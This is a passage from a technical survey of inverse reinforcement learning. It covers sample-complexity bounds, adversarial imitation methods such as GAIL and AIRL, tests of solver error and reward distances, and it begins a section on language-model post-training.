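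Metelli and colleagues assume a generative model, a simulator that returns a sample of the next state for any state and action. Theirs also returns the expert's action in any state. They measure the error between the true and estimated sets by taking each reward in one set, finding the closest reward in the other, and reporting the largest distance in either direction. To bring this error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, any algorithm needs at least on the order of

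$$\frac{T^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(S + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

samples in the worst case, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 states, four actions, ten steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about four billion samples before constants.

A robot in the physical world has no such simulator. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) replaces the simulator with an exploration algorithm, AceIRL. AceIRL tracks how uncertain the reward is at each state and action, and chooses episodes that should most reduce this uncertainty for policies that might still be optimal. An expert has to supply an action in the states that the learner reaches.

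Lindner and colleagues' bound without a simulator equals their bound for uniform sampling with one, but in practice the simulator still saved a lot of data. One experiment had four paths with different chances of moving forward and a reward at the end of one of them. They counted the samples needed to close 60 percent of the gap between the worst policy and the best. On average over 50 random seeds, AceIRL needed 10,780 samples, random exploration needed 17,840, and uniform sampling with the simulator needed 1,900. A simpler version of AceIRL, which goes wherever the current uncertainty is largest, needed 24,180, more than random exploration.

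Zhao and colleagues study two settings without a generative model. In the online setting, the learner explores and sees the expert's action in each state it reaches. In the offline setting, the learner has only a set of recorded episodes with expert labels, which may be the expert's own episodes. The offline bound contains a factor $C$, which grows when the recordings rarely include the states and actions used by the policy for which the user wants the reward to be accurate.

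The next table shows how the main bounds grow, leaving out logarithms and terms that matter less when $\varepsilon$ is small. None of the methods requires knowing the dynamics in advance. The entry for Lindner and colleagues assumes rewards of at most 1.

| Method | Data about the environment | Data about the expert | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues | Simulator, any state and action | Action in any state | $T^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
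| Lindner and colleagues | Exploration | Action in visited states | $T^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Zhao and colleagues, online | Exploration | Action in visited states | $T^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Zhao and colleagues, offline | Recordings | Labels in recorded states | $T^4S^2C/\varepsilon^2$ |

The formulas are hard to compare because $\varepsilon$ has a different meaning in each. For Metelli and colleagues it is an error in individual rewards, for Lindner and colleagues a loss in performance, and for Zhao and colleagues an error in the value of a policy, averaged over the states it visits. The single factor of $S$ for AceIRL is also doubtful, because Zhao and colleagues obtained a bound that grows with $S^2$ when they worked through its proof for the whole feasible set.

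Lazzati and colleagues explain that these guarantees are consistent with the proof that no algorithm can find the true reward. The algorithms learn a rule that accurately turns any $V$ and $c$ into a reward, but the user would have to insert the true $V$ and $c$ to obtain the true reward. In the menu example, the user would already have to know that the expert dislikes the soup by 2.

Zhao and colleagues also prove when planning with an estimated reward $\hat r$ is safe. The estimate must never exceed the true reward $r$ at any state and action, and it must be nearly right for at least one good policy $\pi$. The proof follows the new policy $\hat\pi$, with solver error $\varepsilon'$:

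$$J(\hat\pi, r) \;\ge\; J(\hat\pi, \hat r) \;\ge\; J(\pi, \hat r) - \varepsilon' \;\ge\; J(\pi, r) - \varepsilon - \varepsilon'.$$

The first step uses the underestimate, the second uses the solver's accuracy, and the third uses the accuracy of $\hat r$ on $\pi$. The "soup second" reward fails the condition because it overestimates the soup, while the "muffin only" reward meets it because it overestimates nothing. Their algorithms meet the condition by subtracting a penalty wherever data are scarce, but the result is below the true reward only if the user supplied the right $V$ and $c$. They also extend the guarantees to different target environments that are similar enough to the original, with sample sizes that grow polynomially with their measures of dissimilarity.

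### Scoring rewards by compatibility

The feasible set is also hard to estimate, because it can depend on what the expert does in a single state. Lazzati and colleagues consider a problem in which the agent receives a reward $\theta$ for choosing the first of two actions. If the expert chooses the first action in every state, any $\theta \ge 0$ is feasible. If she chooses the second action in just one of a million states, only $\theta = 0$ is feasible. To rule out such an exception, the learner has to check on the order of a million states, even though the reward has only one parameter.

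They propose to score rewards by the expert's shortfall instead of sorting them into feasible and infeasible:

$$\overline{\mathcal C}(r) = \max_\pi J(\pi, r) - J(\pi_E, r).$$

If $\theta = 1$ and all million states are equally likely, one exception changes this score by only a millionth. The average reward from a loop with near-optimal policies also has a small score, as proved earlier.

Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, explores the environment once, without any reward. For each reward that the user then proposes, it uses the exploration data to estimate the best achievable return and the demonstrations to estimate the expert's return, and accepts the reward if the difference is below a threshold. It needs neither a generative model nor an expert who answers questions. In a finite MDP, exploration takes on the order of $T^3SA\,(S + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to score every possible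 reward to within $\varepsilon$, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. If $d$ known features describe both the rewards and the transitions linearly, the number of episodes grows as $T^5d^2/\varepsilon^2$, regardless of the number of states. They ran no experiments.

Like the feasible set, the score fails to distinguish some rewards that rank the options differently. The "cake first" reward scores 0.01, and so does a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup, which ranks the cake last. The score also depends on scale. Multiplying the reversed reward by 0.005 lowers its score from 2 to 0.01 without changing any preference, so scores are comparable only between rewards of the same scale.

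Using deep reinforcement learning to compute the score would reintroduce solver error. The score would use the solver's return instead of the best achievable return, so it would be too low by exactly the solver error. Under the reversed reward, for example, a solver that never tries the soup earns −1, the same as the expert. The measured score is then 0, and the worst reward in the table looks perfectly compatible.

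### Several imperfect demonstrators

Other people's behaviour can narrow the feasible set, even if none of them is an expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the optimum, and keeps only the rewards consistent with all the limits. If someone always takes the cake and is known to lose at most 0.05 by doing so, the cake's reward must be within 0.05 of the best, which rules out the "soup second" reward.

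Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, as long as the limits are correct. The set is guaranteed to shrink if the new limit is smaller than $\alpha/n$, where $n$ is the number of state-action pairs already seen and $\alpha$ is the share of time the new demonstrator spends outside them. With 100 pairs seen and 20 percent of the time spent elsewhere, any limit below 0.002 guarantees this. That is less strict than it sounds, because Kim and colleagues scale each reward so that its values over all state-action pairs sum to one.

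They also prove that an optimal policy falls short by at most

$$\min\big(\|d - d^*\|_1 + \varepsilon\big)$$

under every reward that remains. The minimum runs over weighted averages of the demonstrators, where $d$ is the averaged visitation distribution, $\varepsilon$ the averaged limit and $d^*$ the optimal policy's distribution. Several specialists who each do part of a task well can therefore replace one expert. If an average of them comes within 0.1 of $d^*$ with an averaged limit of 0.02, the bound is 0.12. Because of the scaling, this is informative only for rewards concentrated on a few state-action pairs. A reward spread evenly over ten pairs has no value above 0.1, so no policy could fall short by 0.12 anyway. A separate theorem doesn't need the demonstrators to be close to optimal, but it requires them to expose every seriously wrong reward.

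Kim and colleagues construct data that make their own bound as small as desired, while the reward learned by a maximum-entropy method, or by a method based on ranking the demonstrators, stays wrong by a fixed amount. However, a constant reward satisfies every limit, because every demonstrator is optimal under it. The limits imply only that some behaviour is good enough, not that any behaviour is bad. In the menu example, the set narrowed by the cake-eater still contains a reward of 1 for the muffin and 0.99 for both the cake and the soup, so a slightly inaccurate solver may still choose the soup. Kim and colleagues therefore add further criteria for choosing a reward from the set.

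### Training a new policy on a finished reward

The ambiguity limits even a loop with a perfect solver. An ordinary loop can do worse, because it corrects the reward only where its policies behave differently from the expert.

Suppose the initial rewards are 0.5 for the muffin, 0.6 for the cake and 0.95 for the soup. Each update adds 0.2 times the difference between how often the expert and the policy choose an item. A solver that never tries the soup begins with the cake, so the update raises the muffin to 0.7 and lowers the cake to 0.4. The solver then switches to the muffin and matches the expert, so all later updates are zero. The soup still has a reward of 0.95, so a new solver that explores better will choose it.

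An exact solver would have tried the soup immediately. After two updates, the rewards would have been 0.9 for the muffin, 0.6 for the cake and 0.55 for the soup, so a new solver would choose the muffin. The two loops end with the same policy but different rewards.

In the most extreme case, the policy is copied from the expert before the loop begins. If the solver barely changes it, the comparison with the expert shows no difference, so the reward keeps its random initial values. Neural-network rewards add another difficulty because they use the same parameters for every state. An update that corrects the reward for the current policy can also raise it in states that earlier policies visited but the current one avoids. A policy trained from scratch behaves almost randomly at first, so it may enter those states.

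Finn and colleagues' pouring robot did far worse with a new policy trained on the finished reward than with the policy trained alongside it. McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) made such retraining the main test in *On the Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They froze learned rewards and trained new policies on them from scratch, in small tabular problems and in continuous control. The new policies could fail even when the original policy had done well. How badly they failed depended on the reward model's design and the mix of trajectories used to train it. The rewards were learned from comparisons between pairs of trajectories, not from demonstrations, so the results apply to IRL only indirectly.

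In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found that policies retrained on the rewards recovered by modern deep inverse reinforcement learning methods are often far weaker than the expert, even in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. Training an ensemble of reward models with a slightly different objective improved the retrained policies.

They address slow retraining separately, with shaping. In the lock with 20 binary choices, a reward for opening the lock has the right optimum, but a new solver will almost never find it. Shaping can pay 0.05 for each correct choice and take back everything collected so far at the first wrong one. Opening the lock still earns a total of 1, and failing still earns 0. A solver that tries both options at each step and keeps the better one now needs at most 40 attempts. EvIL searches for a shaping term with evolution strategies, which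 try many random variations and move towards those that let a new policy learn fastest. Shaping of this kind leaves the best policies unchanged, so it can make a good reward easier to optimise but cannot repair one that favours the soup.

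## What goes wrong with deep reinforcement learning in the loop, and how can it be detected?

Adversarial imitation learning is a popular way to run the loop with neural networks. A network called the discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's states and actions from the learner's, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on a reward computed from the discriminator's output. Policies trained this way often match the expert on standard benchmarks. But these methods violate several assumptions that the guarantees rely on, and their training curves can look normal even when the reinforcement learning solver has failed. Comparing returns under the proposed reward can reveal such a failure, but no routine check can rule one out.

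### How GAIL and AIRL run the loop

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, avoid solving a full reinforcement learning problem for every reward. Each round of their method, GAIL, does the following:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Take one gradient step on the discriminator, so that it separates learner and expert slightly better.
3. Take one policy step with TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far a single step can change the policy.

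Let $D(s,a)$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert (Ho and Ermon use the opposite convention). The policy's reward is $-\log(1-D)$, so it earns more where its behaviour looks like the expert's. For a given policy $\pi$, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{d^{\pi_E}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_E}(s,a) + d^{\pi}(s,a)}.$$

Once the learner matches the expert, this equals 1/2 everywhere and the reward is constant. GAIL therefore produces a policy but no reusable reward.

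Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build a reward $f$ into the discriminator to solve this problem. Their method, AIRL, uses

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

and trains the policy on $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f - \log\pi$. The average of $-\log\pi$ is the policy's entropy, so the policy maximises reward plus entropy, as in maximum-entropy IRL. Fu and colleagues prove that the discriminator's gradient matches the maximum-entropy gradient when the policy is already optimal for $f$. The algorithm, however, only updates the policy in each round and doesn't wait for it to become optimal.

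We can calculate how this affects the reward. Setting AIRL's discriminator equal to the best possible one gives

$$f(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s) + \log\frac{d^{\pi_E}(s)}{d^{\pi}(s)},$$

where $d^\pi(s)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. The first term is a reward that makes the expert optimal. The second depends on how far the learner lags behind. If the expert spends ten times as much of her time on a bridge as the learner does, every action on the bridge gets an extra $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, whether or not she likes bridges. This error disappears only if the learner catches up. The discriminator must also be flexible enough to represent the best one, as Kang points out.

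### Broken assumptions and their symptoms

The guarantees for dual methods assume that the policy has been optimised for the current reward before the reward changes. Taking only one policy step per round breaks this assumption and produces a reward that fits only the latest policy. Fu and colleagues observed that a reward can lose the signal it gave earlier policies, which makes the final reward hard to optimise from scratch. They reduced the problem by also training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

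GAIL can need 25 million environment steps. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (DAC; Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reduces the number by a factor of about ten on average by storing every transition in a replay buffer. But the discriminator then compares the expert with a mixture of all past policies, while the theory assumes a comparison with the current policy only. Importance weights could correct the mismatch, but Kostrikov and colleagues leave them out because they are hard to estimate and DAC works well without them.

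Suppose the learner visited a state as often as the expert does, but only in the latest tenth of the buffer, and never before that. Averaged over the whole buffer, it visits the state a tenth as often as the expert, so $D = 1/1.1 \approx 0.91$ and DAC's reward, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, is 2.3. Comparing the expert with the current policy instead would give a reward of 0. The learner can therefore end up visiting the state more often than the expert until the buffer reflects its new behavior.

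The game between policy and reward partly justifies using the buffer. The reward that best separates the expert from the average of all past policies is the best fixed reward in hindsight. Choosing it in every round is a no-regret strategy if the reward class is convex and the regularisation is suitable. However, the resulting guarantee applies to the mixture of all the policies, and users normally keep only the last one.

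Reinforcement learning algorithms also assume that the reward stays fixed while they train. Whenever the solver draws a stored transition, DAC recomputes its reward with the latest discriminator, but the critic's estimates still partly reflect older rewards. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) separates the changing reward from the changing policy by pausing the policy while continuing to train the discriminator, and reports unstable and uneven rewards. In a full run, such rewards can make the policy's return rise and fall instead of settling.

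The discriminator may also distinguish the learner from the expert too easily. If nothing the learner does resembles the expert's behaviour, $D$ is close to 0 on all of the learner's data. GAIL's rewards for $D = 0.001$ and $D = 0.002$ are about 0.001 and 0.002, a difference too small to guide the solver well. Using $\log D$ as the reward gives a larger difference, with values of −6.9 and −6.2, but this reward falls to minus infinity as $D$ approaches 0, and the regret bounds assume bounded rewards. GAIL's reward becomes too steep near $D = 1$, rising from 4.6 at $D = 0.99$ to 6.9 at $D = 0.999$. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) attributes unstable learning to this steep rise and describes clipping the reward as a remedy.

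Finally, the theory assumes that all episodes have the same length, or that the reward accounts for what happens after an episode ends. GAIL and AIRL implicitly give a reward of zero after the end. Because the reward $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative, the learner gains by prolonging the episode. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the learner goes back to state 1 once before finishing. The best discriminator gives rewards of 0.69 for moving from state 1 to state 2, 1.10 for reaching the goal and 0 for going back. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the learner gets a discounted return of 2.44 and the expert gets 1.78.

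In some tasks, the same bias makes a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a policy for Hopper with a discriminator that always output 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward. Because an episode of Hopper ends when the robot falls, the policy could earn more reward by staying upright longer. It reached about a third of the expert's return and beat behavioural cloning without using any demonstrations. DAC removes the bias by learning a reward for the absorbing state, which follows the end of an episode.

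### Half a million training runs

For *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents to find out which design choices matter. They wrote one program with more than 50 adjustable choices, including four reinforcement learning algorithms and seven ways to regularise the discriminator, and sampled combinations at random. The ten tasks involved five simulated walking robots and a robot hand that turned a pen, opened a door or used a hammer. Each task came with 11 demonstrations.

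They scored each combination by its average return over all of training, using the environment's own reward. They compared options by the 95th percentile of these scores, which is roughly what a user can expect from the best of 13 random combinations. The scores measure imitation, not whether the learned reward is correct.

Rescaling the observations often mattered more than the choice of reward function or reinforcement learning algorithm, helping in some environments and hurting in others. SAC, TD3 and D4PG, which reuse old data, needed far fewer environment steps than PPO and performed about equally well. Absorbing states were crucial where episodes vary in length. Without them, $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than the other rewards in tasks where good behaviour makes episodes longer, but this advantage disappeared when they were added, so it had come largely from the bias that Kostrikov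 and colleagues describe.

On the four easiest tasks, the discriminator needed no explicit regularisation. On harder ones, spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change, worked best overall. Dropout and weight decay were close behind. Discriminators with no regularisation inside the network did best with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, about 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. One possible explanation is that the policy has to learn faster than the reward, as it does in Zeng and colleagues' 2022 method, but Orsini and colleagues suspect that the low rate acts as a regulariser. Their experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

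Ho and Ermon expected that starting GAIL from a cloned policy would speed up learning significantly. Orsini and colleagues found that the cloned policy usually got worse as soon as training began, because the critic and discriminator started from random values. The overall gain from starting with a cloned policy was very small in most environments.

Adding expert transitions to the solver's training data also helped only slightly. Where it helped, the best mixture usually had 16 to 64 times as much learner data as expert data, and on the Humanoid task even one expert transition for every 256 from the learner significantly hurt performance. Wu and Choudhury used far more expert data and reported large speed-ups. They trained the policy for many steps between reward updates and also changed the critic's target, which may explain why the results differ. Orsini and colleagues suggest that expert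 data mostly help when rewards are rare, whereas a discriminator gives a reward at every step. The discriminator may also overfit the demonstrations and score the expert's transitions too highly.

Their most troubling finding is that the best settings depended on the source of the demonstrations. AIRL's reward function performed best with demonstrations generated by reinforcement learning, but $-\log(1-D)$ performed best with human demonstrations of the door and hammer tasks. Human demonstrations also required more regularisation and smaller discriminators with lower learning rates, and results with them were better when the discriminator ignored actions.

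Orsini and colleagues attribute part of this difference to misspecification. The human operators decided when a task was finished, while the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so perhaps no policy could have matched the human data. The divergence behind AIRL's reward becomes infinite if the learner visits a state that the expert never visits, whereas the one behind GAIL's reward stays finite. The study had human data for only two environments, but it shows that a ranking based on synthetic experts may not hold for human experts.

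### Have stronger solvers removed the problem?

Orsini and colleagues achieved excellent imitation on the easier walking tasks with solvers that reuse data, so better solvers and careful tuning have probably removed most of the problems on those tasks. Sen and Bhatnagar (2025) report in *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor-Critic Stabilization* that using a pair of critics to stabilise the value estimates further reduces the number of samples needed to match the expert.

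Other recent work still finds instability. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) adds supervised guidance from the expert's actions to AIRL. On standard control tasks and in poker, its policy approached the expert faster and with less variance than plain AIRL's did. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) compares GAIL with RAIL, which replaces GAIL's reinforcement learning with imitation learning. The table gives the average distance between each episode's return and a smoothed learning curve, so lower numbers mean steadier training.

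| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 6.4 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 10.1 |
| RAIL | 3.5 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.8 |

RAIL is steadier on three tasks and less steady on Ant. A solver that never improves also has a steady curve, so steadiness alone does not show good performance.

Researchers disagree about which component to fix. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) focuses on the function that converts the discriminator's output into a reward, and notes that most earlier work tried to improve the discriminator. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) instead limits how much each update can change the reward. In *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026), a study of Arctic shipping routes, an adversarial method called PEMIRL was unstable with its original objective and needed several special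 settings. Most of these papers propose a new method, which gives the researchers a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of older ones. The comparisons measure returns, samples or variance, not the solver error.

Discriminator accuracy doesn't measure solver error either. An accuracy near 50 percent may mean that the learner behaves like the expert or that the discriminator is weak. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a tabletop game, reports a GAIL run with an accuracy of 55 to 60 percent and a loss of about 0.68, close to the 0.69 that guessing would give. The learner still played poorly. When the researchers probed the discriminator, its output fell steadily as the player's peg got farther from the ball. The discriminator had learned that experts stay near the ball, but the solver, PPO, didn't exploit this. The signal was weak, so the run doesn't prove that PPO was at fault.

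### Testing the learner against the expert

A more informative check compares the learner's return with the expert's under the current reward. Write $J_H(\pi, r)$ for the return including the entropy term, if the method has one. The solver error splits into two parts:

$$\max_\pi J_H(\pi, r) - J_H(\hat\pi, r) = \underbrace{J_H(\pi_E, r) - J_H(\hat\pi, r)}_{\text{measurable difference}} + \underbrace{\max_\pi J_H(\pi, r) - J_H(\pi_E, r)}_{\text{expert's shortfall}}.$$

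If the learner could in principle copy the expert, the expert can't earn more than the optimum. The solver error is therefore at least as large as the measurable difference between what the expert and the learner earn. For example, if the expert earns 5 more than the learner, the solver has missed the optimum by at least 5.

In the lock with 20 binary choices, a learner that chooses at random has almost no chance of earning the reward $\theta$, but it has an entropy of $20\log 2 = 13.86$. The expert opens the lock 90 percent of the time. If its failed attempts spread evenly over the other paths, its entropy is

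$$-0.9\log 0.9 - 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{1{,}048{,}575} \approx 1.71,$$

so it earns $0.9\,\theta + 1.71$. The test detects the failed solver only when this exceeds 13.86, which requires $\theta > 13.5$.

| Updates | θ | Expert's return | Learner's return | Difference | Actual solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 10.8 | 11.4 | 13.9 | −2.4 | 0.05 |
| 150 | 13.5 | 13.9 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 180 | 16.2 | 16.3 | 13.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
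| 500 | 45 | 42.2 | 13.9 | 28.3 | 31.1 |

Here the test fires just after update 150, before $\theta$ passes its correct value of 16.06, so a user who checks regularly can stop the run in time. Near the correct value, the difference almost equals the solver error, because the expert is almost optimal under that reward.

Without the entropy term, the test would flag a failure as soon as $\theta$ is positive, because the expert earns $0.9\,\theta$ and the random learner earns almost nothing. But at $\theta = 5$, even a perfect maximum-entropy solver opens the lock only about once in 7,000 attempts, so the test would wrongly flag it too. The comparison must use the same objective as the solver, which means plain returns for a method without an entropy term.

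The expert's entropy is hard to estimate, because you can't tell from a few failed demonstrations that failures spread over a million paths. With discrete actions, entropy is never negative, so a cautious user can set the expert's entropy to zero. The test then fires at $\theta > 15.4$, still before the weight overshoots. This shortcut doesn't work with continuous actions, because entropy can then be negative.

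The demonstrations' average reward is noisy too. At $\theta = 16.2$, each demonstration earns either 16.2 or nothing, so the average over 25 has a standard error of about 1, compared with a difference of 2.4. The user should also score demonstrations that the reward learner hasn't seen, because a neural network can memorise its training demonstrations and give them rewards that no policy could collect.

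In adversarial methods, a discriminator step is meant to increase the difference in return between expert and learner, so a positive difference just after it shows only that the policy hasn't responded yet. A fair test requires freezing the reward and training the policy until its return stops improving before comparing the two.

### Missed failures and false alarms

A difference of zero does not show that the solver found an optimal policy, because the expert may be far from optimal under the proposed reward. In the first round of the projection algorithm, a rover that stops at the ledge passes the test by 1.15 but falls 5.15 short of the optimum. Passing the test is enough for the imitation guarantee but not for the maximum-entropy gradient.

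The test is least informative when the learner has copied the expert. The two then have equal returns under every reward, so the measured difference is zero. The solver error equals the expert's shortfall from the optimal return, which may be large. A loop that starts from a cloned policy can pass the test in every round even if the solver never changes the policy.

Misspecification can cause a false alarm. If the agent's hand slips in 15 percent of attempts and the expert's doesn't, the best available policy opens the lock 85 percent of the time. At $\theta = 45$, ignoring entropy, that policy earns 38.25 and the expert earns 40.5, so the test shows a shortfall of 2.25 even for a perfect solver. The human demonstrations of opening doors could have the same effect, because the operators could end an episode early and the agent couldn't.

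One remedy is to replace the expert with a policy that the learner can certainly follow. For any available policy $\pi'$,

$$\max_\pi J_H(\pi, r) - J_H(\hat\pi, r) \;\ge\; J_H(\pi', r) - J_H(\hat\pi, r).$$

For example, $\pi'$ can be a behavioural clone with the same inputs and actions as the learner. If it earns more reward than the solver's policy, misspecification cannot explain the gap. Earlier policies from the same loop are also worth scoring, since rerunning them takes little compute.

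### More seeds or a second solver

The same inequality applies to policies from other random seeds or another algorithm. If one run earns 80 and another earns 100 under the same frozen reward, the first has an error of at least 20, but the error of the second remains unknown.

Agreement between seeds is weak evidence that the solver works. Each run on the lock has only a 1.7 percent chance of opening it in the first 180 updates, so ten independent runs have an 84 percent chance of all missing it. A second solver is a better check if it explores differently, for instance by planning backwards from the goal. Replacing SAC with TD3 may reveal little, because both explore through small random variations of the current behaviour.

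Whole IRL runs can also be repeated, but disagreement between their rewards can have several causes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) fitted variants of AIRL to the decisions of 52 participants, using three seeds. For the new variants, the share of decisions predicted correctly differed by at most 0.005 between seeds, but the rewards from two of the seeds had a correlation of only 0.80. The rewards may differ because the solver behaved differently, or because the demonstrations don't determine the reward. In the Arctic shipping study, maximum-entropy IRL without a discriminator recovered almost the same parameters from three seeds, with a cosine similarity above 0.9999. This shows that the result is reproducible, but not that it is correct, because the same error could occur in every run.

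Comparisons between solvers also need enough runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results in deep reinforcement learning can vary greatly with the random seed, and that comparing only a few runs can make a useless change look like an improvement.

### A reward with a known answer

Running the solver on a reward whose best return is known measures its error on that reward exactly. Many benchmarks implicitly do something close to this. Ho and Ermon, and Fu and colleagues, both produced their experts by running TRPO on the true reward, then used TRPO inside the loop, so the solver could reach expert performance at least under the true reward. With human demonstrations, there is no such assurance that the solver can match the expert.

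Fu and colleagues included a similar control when they tested whether rewards transfer to a disabled ant. A policy trained on AIRL's reward scored 130.3, while one trained with TRPO on the true reward scored 315.5. TRPO can therefore train the disabled ant to score much higher than it did with the learned reward. The control doesn't show whether TRPO found the best policy for the learned reward, so part of the difference could still be solver error.

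Under the maximum-entropy model, a user can construct a reward with a known solution for any environment by choosing any policy $\pi_0$ and setting $r(s,a) = \log\pi_0(a \mid s)$. As with the reward copied from the expert's action probabilities, $\pi_0$ is optimal and the best return, including entropy, is exactly zero. If $\pi_0$ takes the quiet route 80 percent of the time and a solver always takes it, the solver's return is $\log 0.8 = -0.22$, so its error is 0.22.

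A solver that fails this test is unlikely to work inside the loop. Passing is much weaker evidence that it will work there, because the test reward gives immediate feedback on every choice, while in the lock the useful reward comes only after 20 correct choices. Adding shaping terms can delay the feedback without losing the known answer, but the rewards that arise in the loop may still be harder in ways the user hasn't thought of.

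### Comparing rewards without training a policy

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduces a distance called EPIC that compares two rewards directly, without a solver. EPIC first removes the effect of shaping from each reward $R$:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The states $S$ and $S'$ and the action $A$ are independent draws from distributions the user chooses. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two results and converts it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Rewards that differ only in scale and shaping have a distance of 0, and perfectly opposed rewards have a distance of 1.

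In the choice between a muffin, a cake and a soup, the true rewards were 1, 0.99 and −1. When all three are equally likely, the distance from the true reward is 0.004 for "cake first", 0.50 for "muffin only", 0.86 for "soup second" and nearly 1 for the reversed reward. This order is sensible, but a large distance doesn't always mean bad behaviour, because a solver in the original environment can use "muffin only" as safely as the true reward.

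A small EPIC distance does give some assurance, because the paper proves that it bounds the loss from optimising one reward instead of the other. In the paper's experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one also predicted the return of policies trained on the learned reward, even in unseen environments. EPIC is therefore useful on benchmarks, where the true reward is available, but in real applications people use IRL because the true reward is unavailable.

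EPIC can still compare rewards from different seeds or solvers. A large distance means that the training procedure affects the reward beyond shaping and scale, but runs that agree may all be wrong. The distance also depends on the chosen distributions, so two rewards can have a small distance between them even if they differ in a state that the distributions rarely include. *STARC* (2023) places EPIC in a broader family of distances that standardise the rewards before comparing them. None of these distances measures solver error, because the calculation doesn't involve the solver's policy.

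### Why there is no routine upper bound

All the comparisons of returns give lower bounds on the solver error. They can show that the solver failed by finding one better policy, but proving that it succeeded requires a statement about every policy.

In a small MDP, dynamic programming can provide such a statement. Ignoring entropy, suppose a function $V$ satisfies

$$V(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

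for every state and action. Then no policy can earn more than $V(s)$ from state $s$, so the difference between $V$ at the start and the learner's return is an upper bound on the solver error. A deep reinforcement learning critic looks like such a function, but anyone can check the inequality only on transitions for which they have data. A critic that has seen only failed attempts at the lock can satisfy it on all of its data and still miss the reward.

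Exploring everything would close the gap, and CATY-IRL can do so in a finite MDP. But a robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states, and the proofs for large state spaces rely on assumptions that are hard to verify.

Crude upper bounds on the error are always available. In the lock, no policy can earn more than $\theta$ in reward or 13.86 in entropy, so the random learner's error is at most about $\theta$. At the correct weight, this bound is 16.06, while the actual error is 2.3. A perfect solver earns 16.17 at the same weight, yet the same argument gives an error bound of 13.75 for it.

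## What changes when the policy is a language model?

In some ways a language model is an easier policy for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) than a robot's controller. Its environment is completely known, practice can start from any point in a text, and pretraining has already brought its behaviour closer to the expert's. But the model may almost never produce a long correct solution, it can exploit mistakes in the learned reward, and every round of practice takes a lot of compute. Researchers have reported good results from training the reward and policy together, but they can't yet bound the solver error.

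### Text as a decision process

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a Markov decision process with the reward missing. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the transition appends the token to the text. Demonstrations are texts, such as summaries or worked solutions, that a person or a stronger model wrote in response to a prompt.

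Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict these texts token by token, so it is behavioural cloning. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes IRL as the same likelihood objective with an added constraint: the policy must be optimal under some reward. The solver usually pays a penalty $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, often the model it started from. For a prompt $q$ and a complete answer $y$, the optimal policy is then

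$$\pi_r(y \mid q) = \frac{1}{Z(q)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)\,\exp\big(r(q,y)/\beta\big).$$

This is the maximum-entropy policy with the reference model in place of a uniform distribution. The reward gradient also has the same form, apart from a factor of $1/\beta$.

A language model only appends tokens, so exactly one sequence of tokens leads to each state. The states therefore form a tree, like the one used to prove that the standard loop can need exponentially many interactions. The learner can't delete a bad token and return to the expert's path, which removes one of the usual reasons for practising in the environment.

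### Adding a reward to likelihood training

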